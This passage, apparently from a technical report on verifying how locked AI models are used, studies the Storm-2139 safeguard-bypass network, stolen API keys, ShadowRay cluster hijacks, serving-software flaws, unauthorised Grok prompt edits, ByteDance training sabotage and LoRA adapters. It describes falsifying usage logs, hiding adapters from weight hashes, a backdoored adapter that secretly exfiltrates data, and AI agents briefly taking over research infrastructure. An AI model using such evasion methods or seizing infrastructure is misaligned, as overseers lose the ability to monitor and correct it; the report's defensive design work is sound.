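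Microsoft calls the network behind this Storm-2139, and its *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the members into three roles. Creators built tools to bypass the service's safeguards. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to customers, often at several levels of service and price. Users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

Microsoft says the group altered the capabilities of the services it reached. The group could have done this without changing a model. Tools that work through a customer's account can change what the service will produce without altering the weights or the approved program, so the measurement would stay the same.

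Microsoft revoked the group's access and sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members began to blame one another, some apparently by writing to Microsoft's lawyers. In February Microsoft amended its complaint to name four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. By then it had also identified two people in the United States, whom it did not name, and was preparing criminal referrals.

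Microsoft noticed this misuse itself, apparently because of the content being generated with the keys. Its records could link a request to a key and the key to a customer, but that customer was a victim of the misuse. An email to Microsoft's lawyers described one proxy, a relay for other people's requests, with more than 3,500 users, a figure nobody has confirmed. If it is roughly right, thousands of people's requests could have appeared in the logs under the names of a few unsuspecting companies.

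Microsoft took about seven months to get from the first discovery to the four names, even with a court order, a seized website and informers. An inspector working under an international agreement might have none of these. From the service's own records, the inspector would learn that a violation had happened, but might blame the wrong party.

A lock on the weights would have made no difference here either, since every request came through the provider's own service with valid credentials. The privacy that often comes with a lock could have made things worse, because a provider that cannot see outputs, as in NVIDIA's architecture, could not have noticed the images.

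### A third key, and what gave the thieves away

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes a similar theft (METR, 2026). In March 2026 one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine. A fault in the researcher's app silently switched off the login check, which left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker took an API key from it and used publicly available models for three weeks. The usage was worth about $600,000, or some $28,600 a day, although the models' developer had given METR the credits for free.

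METR missed this for several reasons. Its normal evaluations use very large amounts of computing power, and its staff were used to odd error messages about usage limits. Its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. METR wasn't paying, so no bill arrived. It also had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key. Eventually its staff realised that the increase did not come from any evaluation.

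Anthropic learned of its incident from a tip, Microsoft from forbidden content and METR from unexplained usage volume. Someone who kept quiet, made ordinary-looking requests and used little would have avoided all three kinds of detection. The engineering firm's employee in the earlier example kept quiet and used little, and although the requests did not look ordinary, nobody was reading them.

ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use a stolen key against the customer who owned it, and caught several of them only by looking at many requests over time. Anthropic keeps records longer partly for this reason. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic introduced 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs for its Mythos-class models, with no opt-out, even for customers whose contracts had promised no retention.

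Keeping records for 30 days would have covered the two weeks of Mythos access and METR's three weeks. That suits a company that watches its traffic continuously, but an inspector who visits every 90 days would find records for only the last 30.

Customers with confidential data dislike having it retained for even 30 days. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). Any such arrangement makes a missed violation hard for an inspector to find later, because once the prompts are gone, only the monitor's original verdict remains.

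### Better checks on the caller

Each of these thefts exposed a weakness in how the service identified its callers. The remedies are fairly ordinary, and the table gives a rough judgement of how each remedy would have worked.

| Remedy | Mythos Preview | Storm-2139 | METR's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting customers at sign-up | No: the vendor was approved | No: the customers were genuine | No: METR was genuine |
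| Binding the key to a device | Partly: outsiders would have needed the contractor's device | Probably: a copied key would not have worked | Partly: the attacker also controlled the machine |
| Limiting the key to named models | Probably | No | It had already limited the damage |
| Limiting each customer's usage | Unlikely | Partly: thieves can spread use over many keys | Yes, if the limit was low enough |

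Vetting customers helps least, because in all three cases the approved customer was real and someone else was using its access. Checking each individual would help more, but only if the checks are serious. Outside vendors had vetted the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms, and Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

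Vetting is also less likely to prevent a leak when many people have access. Lindner estimated that thousands of people had access to Mythos across the approved companies and called a leak nearly inevitable. Suppose 5,000 people hold credentials, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of losing them or lending them to a friend. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one leak that year is over 99 per cent. Even if very careful vetting cut each person's risk to one in 10,000, the chance of a leak would still be about 39 per cent.

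Binding a key to a device protects against copying. The customer's computer creates a pair of keys in a security chip, which never releases the private key, and the service registers the public one. When the customer connects, the chip signs a nonce from the service, much as in attestation, except that here the service is verifying the customer's machine. A string found on a public website would then not grant access, which would have removed Storm-2139's main way in.

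It works less well when the thief controls the device or its owner is helping. METR's attacker had lasting access to the researcher's machine and could have sent requests from there until METR shut it down. A contractor who wanted to share Mythos with friends could have relayed their questions. But a relay leaves more evidence, such as one device that is busy at all hours, and the service only has to block that device.

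Companies already use controls like this elsewhere. ai.rud.is lists device authorisation, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication of privileged accounts among the measures that protect Anthropic's weights. Asking thousands of outside users to do the same would cost more and annoy them, but it seems reasonable for a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

A cheaper remedy would probably have been the most useful in the Mythos case. A service can attach to each key a list of the models it may open and refuse requests for any others. Guessing the address of an unlisted model would then not give access to it. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the group had needed only a contractor, a pattern in web addresses and a guess on the first day, and concluded that access controls are a policy rather than an architecture. That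 is too pessimistic about these lists, because software can enforce them on every request. METR's experience also supports them. It kept separate credentials for public and sensitive models, so the stolen key opened only models that anyone could buy.

A usage limit would have helped METR most. Since the theft, METR has added spending alerts where possible, started monitoring for unusual use of keys and made its credentials expire sooner. But a limit has to be higher than the customer's own usage on its busiest day, so a thief can use a heavy user's key a great deal without reaching it. Thieves can also spread their usage over many keys. The alleged 3,500 users of the Storm-2139 proxy, divided among 100 keys, would average 35 per key, which a large company might not notice. And even a few hundred well-chosen requests can violate a ban on offensive cyber operations.

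ai.rud.is reports Anthropic's concern that stricter customer verification and other limits on access make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. But if hardware locking makes stolen weights useless, a working credential becomes the better target, so an operator who installs the lock should expect more attempts to steal its customers' keys.

Anthropic, Microsoft and METR all wanted the misuse to stop, but under an agreement between rival states, the operator may want it to continue. The operator also normally decides who gets an access key, so it could register a military unit as an engineering firm or issue a second key in a real customer's name. To prevent this, the approved program would have to check callers against a list signed by the inspector. The key service could then refuse any program without that check, and attestation would then help establish who is using the model.

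The signed list would stop the operator from secretly adding customers, but it would not stop a listed customer from lending out its access. It would not stop the engineering firm's employee either, even on a registered laptop. The inspector would therefore also need a usage record that the operator cannot alter.

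## Hijacked cluster software: the ShadowRay campaigns

The orchestration software on a large cluster already logs the jobs it assigns to each machine, and an inspector might use that log as evidence of how people use the cluster. Between 2023 and 2025, intruders took over many clusters that ran Ray, a popular open-source orchestration program, and Ray's records showed only part of what they did.

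### How Ray runs a job

Ray spreads a program across many machines, which helps when a model is too big for one machine's memory. Uber, Amazon and OpenAI use it, according to Anyscale, the company that maintains it.

A user submits a job by sending the cluster a command that starts the program, along with a description of the files and software packages it needs. The user can then disconnect, and the job runs until it finishes or fails. The program's code specifies how many processors and accelerators each part needs. Ray finds a machine with enough of them free, reserves them, and sets a variable that identifies which accelerators the program should use.

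According to Ray's *Resources* page, these reservations are "logical" and don't limit what a program physically uses. Most machine-learning software respects the variable, but a program can ignore it and use every accelerator on the machine, according to Ray's *Accelerator Support* page. Suppose the secret fine-tuning at the example facility ran as a Ray job on eight machines with eight accelerators each, and requested one accelerator per machine. Over three days it could use 4,608 accelerator-hours while Ray reserved 576. So even without an intruder or tampering, the reservations show what jobs requested, which may be much less than they used.

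A developer can also bypass the jobs interface by logging in to a machine in the cluster and starting a program there directly. According to Ray's overview of jobs, the interface can list such a program but cannot otherwise monitor or manage it.

Ray's designers assumed that all of this would happen on a closed network. The machines constantly exchange data and status messages, and the software exists to run whatever code its users send. According to Ray's *Security* page, Ray does not distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder. Ray also does not isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other. Whoever provides the machines must therefore keep strangers out of the cluster, because anyone inside it can run any code.

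That assumption is reasonable for a company that trusts its own engineers but not for an inspector, because the operator under inspection is always inside the boundary.

### Two waves of intrusion

In March 2024, Oligo Security, an application security company, reported that attackers were getting into Ray clusters whose owners had left them open to the internet. Ray had no login check on its jobs interface, so anyone who could reach it could run code. Oligo called the campaign ShadowRay.

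Thousands of servers were exposed, and Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines. On most of the clusters, the intruders had installed cryptocurrency miners or opened connections for sending further commands. The oldest trace dated from 5 September 2023, so the attackers had had access to the hardware for about seven months. Oligo valued the machines that might have been compromised at almost $1 billion.

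Oligo's researchers found much of this by reading job histories on the exposed dashboards, the web pages Ray provides for monitoring a cluster. They also found database passwords and access tokens for OpenAI's services, so a hijacked cluster can also lead to the kind of credential theft described earlier. One compromised cluster was running a model that answered users' queries in real time. An intruder could have changed the requests or answers, though Oligo did not report that anyone had.

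*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second wave, which Oligo discovered in early November 2025 and attributed to different attackers. By then, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand. Some were decoys that security researchers had set up, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. One victim had a cluster of more than a thousand machines that would cost over $3 million a year to rent.

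The attackers again mined cryptocurrency. They also stole data, flooded websites with traffic and used captured clusters to look for new ones. They spread within a cluster using Ray's ordinary scheduling, which places a job on any machine a user names. The campaign may have started in September 2024, about 14 months before Oligo noticed it. GitLab, a code-hosting site that the attackers used to distribute their software, removed their account on 5 November 2025. They moved to GitHub, which blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account there within two hours. The campaign was still active when Oligo published its findings on 18 November.

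### A design decision

Anyscale had explained its position before either report, in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), after outside researchers told it about five flaws in Ray. The company said it had fixed four but left the fifth, the missing authentication, because it did not consider this "a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray exists to run code remotely, so anyone who can reach a cluster is supposed to be able to run code on it. Anyscale also feared that users would trust a login check too much and neglect to isolate their networks. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication later.

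About two years later, version 2.52.0 added optional token authentication, which requires anyone connecting to supply a secret string. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) still marks the original flaw as disputed (*CVE-2023-48022 Detail*). The new check is off by default, and someone tried to register that as a separate vulnerability. The body that had issued the entry withdrew it, citing the vendor's security model (NVD, *CVE-2025-34351*).

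Anyscale was right that a login check wouldn't limit what an authorised user runs, but its reliance on closed networks has worked less well. Many owners plainly left theirs open, and attackers can sometimes get into a closed one. In August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said attackers were exploiting a separate Ray flaw, which could let them in when a developer running Ray visited a malicious website. Version 2.52.0 fixes that flaw too, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to act, according to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026).

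An agreement that relied on Ray's security model would therefore require the inspector to check the network as well as the software. Even a perfectly closed network would not stop misuse by people who already have access to it.

### Why the cluster's own log is not enough

The intruders in the second wave hid part of their use from the cluster's monitoring. Lumelsky and Elbaz show a Ray dashboard that displayed no GPU use while a miner was apparently running. The job histories were more informative because they still contained commands the intruders had submitted.

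A log from a compromised cluster can therefore help reveal a violation. An intruder has little reason to add incriminating entries, so any that remain are worth following up. But an inspector usually wants evidence that nothing forbidden happened, which requires a complete log.

Nobody can rely on a log being complete after a compromise, because it contains only what some program wrote. Whoever controls that program, or the machine it runs on, can change the entries or stop them. Digital signatures don't solve this if the signing key is on the same machine, because an intruder with access to the key can produce valid signatures.

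Suppose the example facility sends the inspector a signed log every hour, and an intruder takes control at noon on Tuesday. The intruder can't alter the entries that the inspector already has, but from one o'clock can report 64 busy accelerators as idle in logs with valid signatures. The inspector won't know that anything has changed. If the intrusion is discovered later, the inspector will have to doubt every entry since the cluster was last known to be clean, which could have meant 14 months of records in the second ShadowRay wave.

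A dishonest operator already administers the software, so it doesn't need to break in. If the inspector found traces of undeclared training, the operator could blame them on a real or invented intrusion by criminals, and the cluster's log would be poor evidence either way. Oligo saw several criminal groups on the same machines, shutting down each other's miners, so even an accurate log could include the work of several unknown parties.

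The inspector needs to compare the log with a measurement of accelerator use that does not pass through the cluster's software, such as a reading from an external power meter. If the meter shows high power draw while a dashboard reports the GPU as idle, the inspector has good reason to doubt the dashboard.

### Flaws in the serving software

Serving software is closer to the model than a scheduler is. It handles the decrypted weights, so at the example facility it would run inside the protected environment. It also has to accept outside requests, so anyone who can send a request may be able to exploit a flaw in it.

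NVIDIA's Triton is a widely used program for serving models. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a chain of flaws through which an outsider without credentials could take over the server, then steal models, read users' data or change the model's answers. Wiz reported the flaws on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix, version 25.07, on 4 August. Two days later, CISA recorded no exploitation in an assessment carried by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database.

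The latest version of Triton was vulnerable for those 81 days, so an inspector who insisted on it would still have approved vulnerable software. If an intruder had used the flaws to take over the server, any usage record the server wrote would have had the same weakness as Ray's log.

A later flaw affected vLLM, a program for running language models that is downloaded more than three million times a month. According to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, an attacker could run commands on a server by sending it a malicious request. Version 0.14.1 fixes the flaw. Orca Security adds that it affected only servers set up for video or other multimodal models, and that nobody had confirmed an attack when the details came out. A software image without unneeded video features would have been safe from this flaw, which supports the case for small images.

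Attackers have since targeted other parts of the same stack. Forkast, a news site, reported that in September 2026 CISA added a flaw in Starlette, a web framework that vLLM is built on, to its list of flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A month later, LMCache, an add-on for vLLM, had a critical flaw with no fix available. The flaw lets outsiders run code if the operator has exposed one of LMCache's servers to the network, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026). As with Ray, safety depends on a network setting that a launch measurement may not cover.

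None of these cases involved a locked frontier model. The ShadowRay intruders mostly wanted computing power for mining, and they took it from clusters their owners had left exposed. Oligo doesn't describe any victim as using a protected environment. Some kept proprietary models in ordinary files on the compromised machines, where encryption might have prevented theft. Oligo has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells software that detects such intrusions, but its findings are good evidence that outsiders can use other people's clusters for months without the owners noticing. They are weaker evidence about how long someone could misuse a well-guarded model. A well-run facility would be harder to enter, but a few hundred forbidden requests would also be much harder to notice than mining software running day and night.

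### The scheduler outside and inside the protected environment

The damage a hijacker could do at the example facility would depend heavily on where the scheduler runs. NVIDIA's design leaves it on the host, outside the protected environment. An operator might instead run Ray inside the protected environment, because a model that spans several machines needs software to divide the work between them, and that software may handle unencrypted data.

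| Hijacker's aim | Scheduler outside | Scheduler inside |
|---|---|---|
| Run unrelated jobs | Yes, on accelerators that the locked model isn't using | Yes, on accelerators assigned to the protected environment |
| Query the model | Only if the approved program fails to check callers | Yes, bypassing its filter and log |
| Fine-tune the model | Only if the approved program can train | Yes |
| Read the weights | No | Yes |
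| Falsify the usage record | Can block its delivery, but not rewrite it if the approved program signs it | Yes |

The table assumes that the protected environment has no exploitable flaw, and that a scheduler inside it accepts new code and runs that code with access to the model.

When the scheduler is outside the lock, the lock still does most of what its designers intended. A hijacker can stop or delay the service, but any extra copy of the approved program would appear in the key service's log. The larger problem is that the hijacker can use hardware that the locked model isn't using. If 1,000 of the 10,000 accelerators are idle, that gives the hijacker 720,000 accelerator-hours in a 30-day month to mine cryptocurrency or train another model. Attestation from the locked model's machines would not reveal this.

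Moving the scheduler inside makes it part of the measured image, so the host can no longer replace it unnoticed. But if that scheduler is Ray with its jobs interface open, the inspector has approved a program that runs any code it receives. A hijacker could then put new code next to the decrypted weights by submitting a normal job, without needing a software bug or changing the launch measurement.

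Splitting the work would be safer. A general scheduler outside could choose which machines start the approved program, while a small component inside divided up the model's calculations and accepted no new code after launch. The operator would lose flexibility, because each new kind of job would need a new image and the inspector's approval. Turning on Ray's token authentication would be much easier and would have kept out most of the ShadowRay intruders, but it would not restrain the operator's own staff, who would hold the tokens.

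## Staff who altered running systems: Grok and ByteDance

The people who run an AI service change it constantly as part of their work, and the same access lets them make unapproved changes. Staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this twice in 2025. At ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, an intern interfered with colleagues' training runs in 2024. Neither company has reported a theft of weights.

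### Two edits to Grok's instructions

Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers questions on Musk's social network X. Like most chatbots, it works from standing instructions, often called a system prompt, that the service places before each user's question. Someone who edits these instructions can change how the model answers everyone without training it or changing its weights, and the edit takes almost no computing time.

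In February 2025 Grok was briefly instructed to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. xAI let users read the instructions, and several found the line and posted about it on X. The company reversed the edit after users reported it, and Babuschkin said it was "obviously not in line with our values", according to The Decoder (2025).

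The second edit took effect at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok started raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that an unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process.

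xAI then began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub and promised extra checks to stop employees from changing them without review. It also said it was setting up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems miss, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Users found the February edit by reading Grok's instructions and noticed the May edit from its answers. Publishing the instructions makes it easier to find edits by reading them, but someone reading them on GitHub cannot tell whether Grok is running the same text. The May edit was unusually conspicuous, and the public would have had almost nothing to notice if it had applied only to a narrow kind of question or to one customer's account.

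A less noticeable edit would still have left some evidence inside xAI. The change history would probably show it if the editor had used the normal tools, and stored conversations would contain the altered answers. But xAI controls both records, so an inspector who arrived a month later would depend on what the company had kept. Many of the public replies from 14 May disappeared the same day.

### Interference with training at ByteDance

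*被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), from the Chinese business account 申妈的朋友圈, describes an internal notice of 5 November 2024 in which ByteDance told its staff what the intern had done. The intern worked in the commercial products and technology department and was unhappy with how his team shared out its resources. In June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to attack the training of a team research project. ByteDance dismissed him in August and referred the matter to his university.

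ByteDance publicly confirmed the dismissal only on 19 October, after posts about the case had spread widely on Chinese social media (Fortune, 2024). It said the interference had not affected its online operations or any other commercial project. It also said the claim that the incident had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars was exaggerated (TechNode, 2024).

In October 2026 the intern gave his own version on a podcast, and former colleagues responded with a long document. *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), by the technology commentary account 字母榜, compares their claims with ByteDance's.

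| | ByteDance | The intern | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About two months | About five times in about ten days | March to the end of July 2024 |
| Target | A team research project | One other intern's programs | Two projects, one of them a large video-generation effort |
| Motive | Unhappiness over shared resources | Stopping an intern who shut down other people's jobs | Competition for GPUs, by implication |

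The colleagues say the video project's training runs at first failed every day or two, and later barely lasted two or three hours. During the worst weeks, teams in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the runs day and night. The interference looked like random software or hardware faults. The intern was in the troubleshooting chat and attended meetings about the failures, so he could follow what his colleagues suspected.

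On 30 July a team member found altered code on one machine by chance. The machine's login records showed that only its owner and the intern had used it. The intern said he had wanted to study the code, and the team did not pursue the matter further that day. The next day a colleague found many suspicious files in the intern's personal directory.

Some of the colleagues have backed this account under their own names. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技) checked the backgrounds of three of them and reports in *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) that two were joint first authors on the video project. That gives them first-hand knowledge and also a grievance. No court is known to have confirmed their allegations.

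The lawsuit has not settled the dispute over scale either. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) reports that ByteDance asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The court awarded 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the larger claim and the apology. Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the ruling, reported that it also stripped the intern of all his wages, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The intern says the 500,000 yuan itself equals his three years' wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The judgment has not been made public, so the small award could reflect the terms of his contract as much as the damage he did.

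In all of these accounts, colleagues investigated because training kept failing. If the altered code had changed only what the model learned and left training stable, they would have had no reason to watch the machines all night. The evidence they found was entirely internal, and outsiders first heard of the case through rumours more than two months after the discovery.

The colleagues also say the intern provided PixArt, an open-source image-generating model, for daily internal testing and described it as his own project's model. They say the program silently added the word "City" to every request so that testers would not recognise PixArt's pictures, and that testers noticed city buildings in the backgrounds but could not explain them. Neither ByteDance nor the intern had responded to the new claims when 凤凰网科技 published them. If the allegation is true, people who knew the field well and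 used the service every day could not tell from its outputs which model was producing them, which is close to the problem an inspector would face.

### Making one person's access insufficient

Two-person approval means no change takes effect until someone other than its author approves it. Software has to enforce the rule, because xAI already had a review process in May 2025 and someone got around it.

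Suppose 20 engineers can edit a service's instructions, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance in a given year of being willing to make a forbidden change. If one person can make the change alone, the chance that at least one of the 20 is willing is about 18 per cent. If the change needs two people, the chance that at least two are willing is about 1.7 per cent.

That estimate assumes that an honest reviewer understands what they are approving. In the alleged PixArt substitution, the intern gave an engineer a packaged program to deploy, and the engineer could not easily tell what it did by reading it. A second person who approves an unreadable file adds little protection. According to OpenAI, AI agents under test took control of parts of the company's research infrastructure in July 2026, so an insider could also be an AI agent. Approval should therefore require a physical device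 that a human must touch, because an agent may be able to use any credential stored on a computer.

Signed configuration lets a machine check the approval. Each approver uses a private key to sign the exact text of the instructions and any other settings. The serving program holds the matching public keys and loads a configuration only if it has enough valid signatures. If someone edits the file directly on the server, the program rejects it. The signed text also needs a version number so that the program can reject withdrawn instructions.

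Neither control tells an outsider which instructions are in force. For that, the protected environment has to measure them. Let s stand for the standing instructions. With P for the program, W for the weights and x for the request, as before, the answer is

y = P(W, s, x).

The launch measurement described earlier, m = H(P, c), does not cover instructions that the program reads from an ordinary file after launch. The remedy is to include them:

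m′ = H(P, c, s).

The simplest way to do this is to build the instructions into the image, but every edit then requires a new image and a restart. A more flexible way is to have the approved program hash the instructions each time it loads them and add the hash to the evidence that the hardware signs. Intel's TDX has registers for measurements made after launch.

xAI publishes a text but gives readers no proof that Grok uses it. A hash in an attestation proves which text is in use, but readers still need the published file because the hash does not reveal the text. With both, anyone could hash the file and compare the result with the attestation.

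| Control | What attestation can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | The program demands two signatures | That two people read the change, or acted freely |
| Signed configuration | Which public keys the program accepts | Who holds the private keys |
| Measured instructions | The hash of the text in force when the evidence was signed | What the text says, unless someone discloses it |

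This depends on where the instructions enter. In NVIDIA's architecture, the application developer's gateway handles prompts outside the measured virtual machine. If the gateway adds the standing instructions, s, to each request, the machine receives them as part of x, and no measurement covers them. For a measurement to cover s, the approved program would have to add it. Even then, the gateway could add other instructions to the request, so an inspector would need a record of the whole input the model received.

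Measurement would have helped detect altered code at ByteDance if the training machines had run inside a protected environment, which is still unusual. The colleagues allege that the intern disguised changed files as untouched ones, but the files' hashes would still have been different. However, researchers change their training code many times a day, so keeping a list of approved measurements would have slowed the whole team.

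### When the operator approves the change

In July 2025 xAI itself changed Grok's instructions, telling the chatbot to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that users accused the company of tilting Grok to the right. Like the February edit, this one changed a few lines of text about which sources to trust, but this time the company stood behind the change. After the May incident, a critic quoted by Newsday had said that it is "awfully easy" for those in charge of such systems to manipulate the version of the truth the systems give.

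The ByteDance intern drew a similar distinction. He said the colleague he was retaliating against had also stopped other people's programs, but more openly, because the colleague had administrator rights. If so, the cluster's records would show those stoppages as routine administration.

Under an agreement between states, the most serious insider may be the operator, or a government that can give the operator orders. Suppose the model at the example facility has standing instructions to refuse offensive cyber work, and a security ministry asks the operator to remove that instruction for one customer. Two employees review the new text and sign it. The program accepts both signatures, and the change history correctly records their names and the time. The operator has then broken the agreement even though every internal control worked.

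The 1.7 per cent estimate does not apply here because it assumes that the two engineers decide independently. An order from above makes them both willing at once. Adding a third or even a tenth signatory from the same company would change little. More people could then disclose the order, but the state could make doing so a crime.

Someone outside the operator's control therefore has to hold one of the keys. Loading new instructions could require the inspector's signature, as could changing the key-release policy. This would be a heavy burden for a commercial service, because companies revise their instructions often and the operator would have to show each draft to an inspector who may work for a rival state.

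A lighter arrangement would let the operator edit the text freely but require the approved program to send the inspector a hash of every version it loads. The inspector could later ask to see the text behind any hash. The operator could not substitute a harmless text, because its hash would not match. A refusal would itself be informative. In the example, the inspector would learn that one customer had received separate instructions since a certain date. But the inspector would discover the violation only afterwards, when the ministry might already have what it wanted.

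Another option is to divide the instructions into a fixed part, which contains the bans and needs the inspector's signature, and a free part that the operator can change. However, the model reads both parts as text, so the operator could use the free part to tell it to disregard the fixed one. A separate filter in the approved program would enforce a ban more reliably, since the operator could not switch it off by rewriting the instructions. The operator might also leave the instructions alone and train the unwanted behaviour into an adapter.

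## Fine-tuning a locked model without copying it

Training new behaviour into an adapter requires more than the software that serves the model. Whether an operator can do this training while the model stays locked depends on which programs the key-release policy approves.

### What training needs that inference does not

During inference, numbers called activations pass through the model's layers in one direction, and the software can discard most of them as it goes. Training starts the same way, but the software keeps the activations and compares the model's output with the desired answer. It then works backwards through the layers, calculating a gradient for each weight being trained. The gradient measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Finally, a part of the software called the optimizer adjusts the weights.

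Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose a way for customers to audit fine-tuning services. With slightly different symbols, they describe each training step as

(Wₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = Update(Wₜ, oₜ, gₜ, η),

where W stands for the weights, o for the optimizer's stored state, g for the gradients and η for settings such as the size of each adjustment. A common optimizer, AdamW, stores two running averages for every weight. Training all the weights of a trillion-parameter model therefore means holding about three trillion extra numbers (one gradient and two averages per weight) as well as the activations. The operator also needs training data and somewhere to save the result.

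A software image built only for inference can omit the code for gradients and updates, accept no training data and have no way to save a model file. To train the model, the operator would have to replace the image or exploit a flaw in it. This is a real barrier, provided the image no longer contains any training functions that came with PyTorch.

An inference-only image can still allow fine-tuning if it loads any adapter it receives. Someone could improve an adapter by trial and error, changing it slightly, running the model on test questions and keeping the change if the answers got better. This is slow, but it needs only inference. The image should therefore also restrict which adapters it loads.

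A fine-tuning service lets customers train a locked model without copying its weights. The service's image contains the training code, the key-release policy lets that image decrypt the weights, and customers supply the data. Attestation will pass regardless of what the data trains the model to do.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

The usual kind of adapter uses a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a weight matrix W, the altered matrix is

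W′ = W + BA,

where B and A are two much thinner matrices. Training changes only B and A and leaves W alone. The software normally also multiplies BA by a scaling factor, which sets how strongly the adapter affects the model.

If a matrix is 8,192 by 8,192 and its adapter has rank 16, then B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192. The rank is the narrow dimension of these thin matrices.

| | Training the whole matrix | Training the adapter |
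|---|---|---|
| Numbers to train | 67,108,864 | 262,144 |
| Gradients and optimizer state | 201,326,592 | 786,432 |

The adapter has 0.39 per cent as many parameters as the matrix, and the memory for gradients and optimizer state shrinks in proportion. But training still needs the decrypted base model, because each training step runs forwards and backwards through it.

An adapter for 160 such matrices would contain about 42 million numbers and take up 84 megabytes at two bytes each. A one-terabyte model is about 12,000 times as large. An inspector watching the network for copied weights would have little chance of noticing the adapter leave, although the adapter would be of little use without its base model.

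A small adapter can change a model's behaviour considerably. Red Hat, a software company, reproduced a demonstration of this. A rank-16 adapter, trained on 270 examples in about six minutes, made a small model secretly send confidential drug research to an outside address. The model's answers looked normal while it did this, and it still handled ordinary emails correctly.

### Why the base model's hash still matches

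When a list of numbers v reaches the altered matrix, the software can calculate

W′v = Wv + B(Av).

It computes the two parts separately and adds the results, so W never changes in storage or in memory. Some software merges BA into W to save time, but that changes only the copy in memory. In both cases, an inspector who hashes the stored weights, as at the example facility, gets the expected hash. Retraining every weight would instead produce a new file as large as the model, with a different hash.

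The adapter may not be present when the inspector arrives. According to Red Hat, one setting in vLLM lets users load and remove adapters without restarting the server or changing any files on disk. The setting is off by default because the developers meant it only for local work, but Red Hat says some production systems have it on because their owners copied a development configuration.

In the notation used earlier, an adapter a is one more input to the program:

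y = P(W, a, s, x).

The measurement that covers the standing instructions, m′ = H(P, c, s), is the same with or without the adapter. The evidence therefore has to cover the base model and adapter too:

m″ = H(P, c, s, W, a).

Here a has to include the scaling factor as well as B and A. Otherwise the operator could submit an adapter for testing with the factor set near zero, so that the adapter does almost nothing, and then serve it at full strength.

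In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) describe a service they built that covers most of this. They argue that approval must extend to the base model, the adapter, its scaling and the tokenizer. Their program runs from a fixed, read-only image. It checks the adapter's bytes inside the protected environment and builds the model from those same bytes.

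This last precaution matters because a file can change after someone has checked it. *Pickle in the Middle*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes such a flaw in the tools for Vertex AI, Google's service for training and running models. The researchers could replace a customer's model in the two and a half seconds after its upload, before Google's service read it. Google fixed the flaw in two steps, on 31 March and 15 April 2026. If an inspector had recorded the hash of the uploaded model, the record would have been correct, but the service would have loaded a different file.

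Li and colleagues found that their checks and encrypted connections added only about 1 per cent to the time the same model took to run in the same protected environment without them. But they ran everything on a processor, without an accelerator. Their cloud platform also reported an out-of-date security version, so they relaxed their policy to accept it. An inspector who insisted on current versions might therefore have to reject a commercial cloud.

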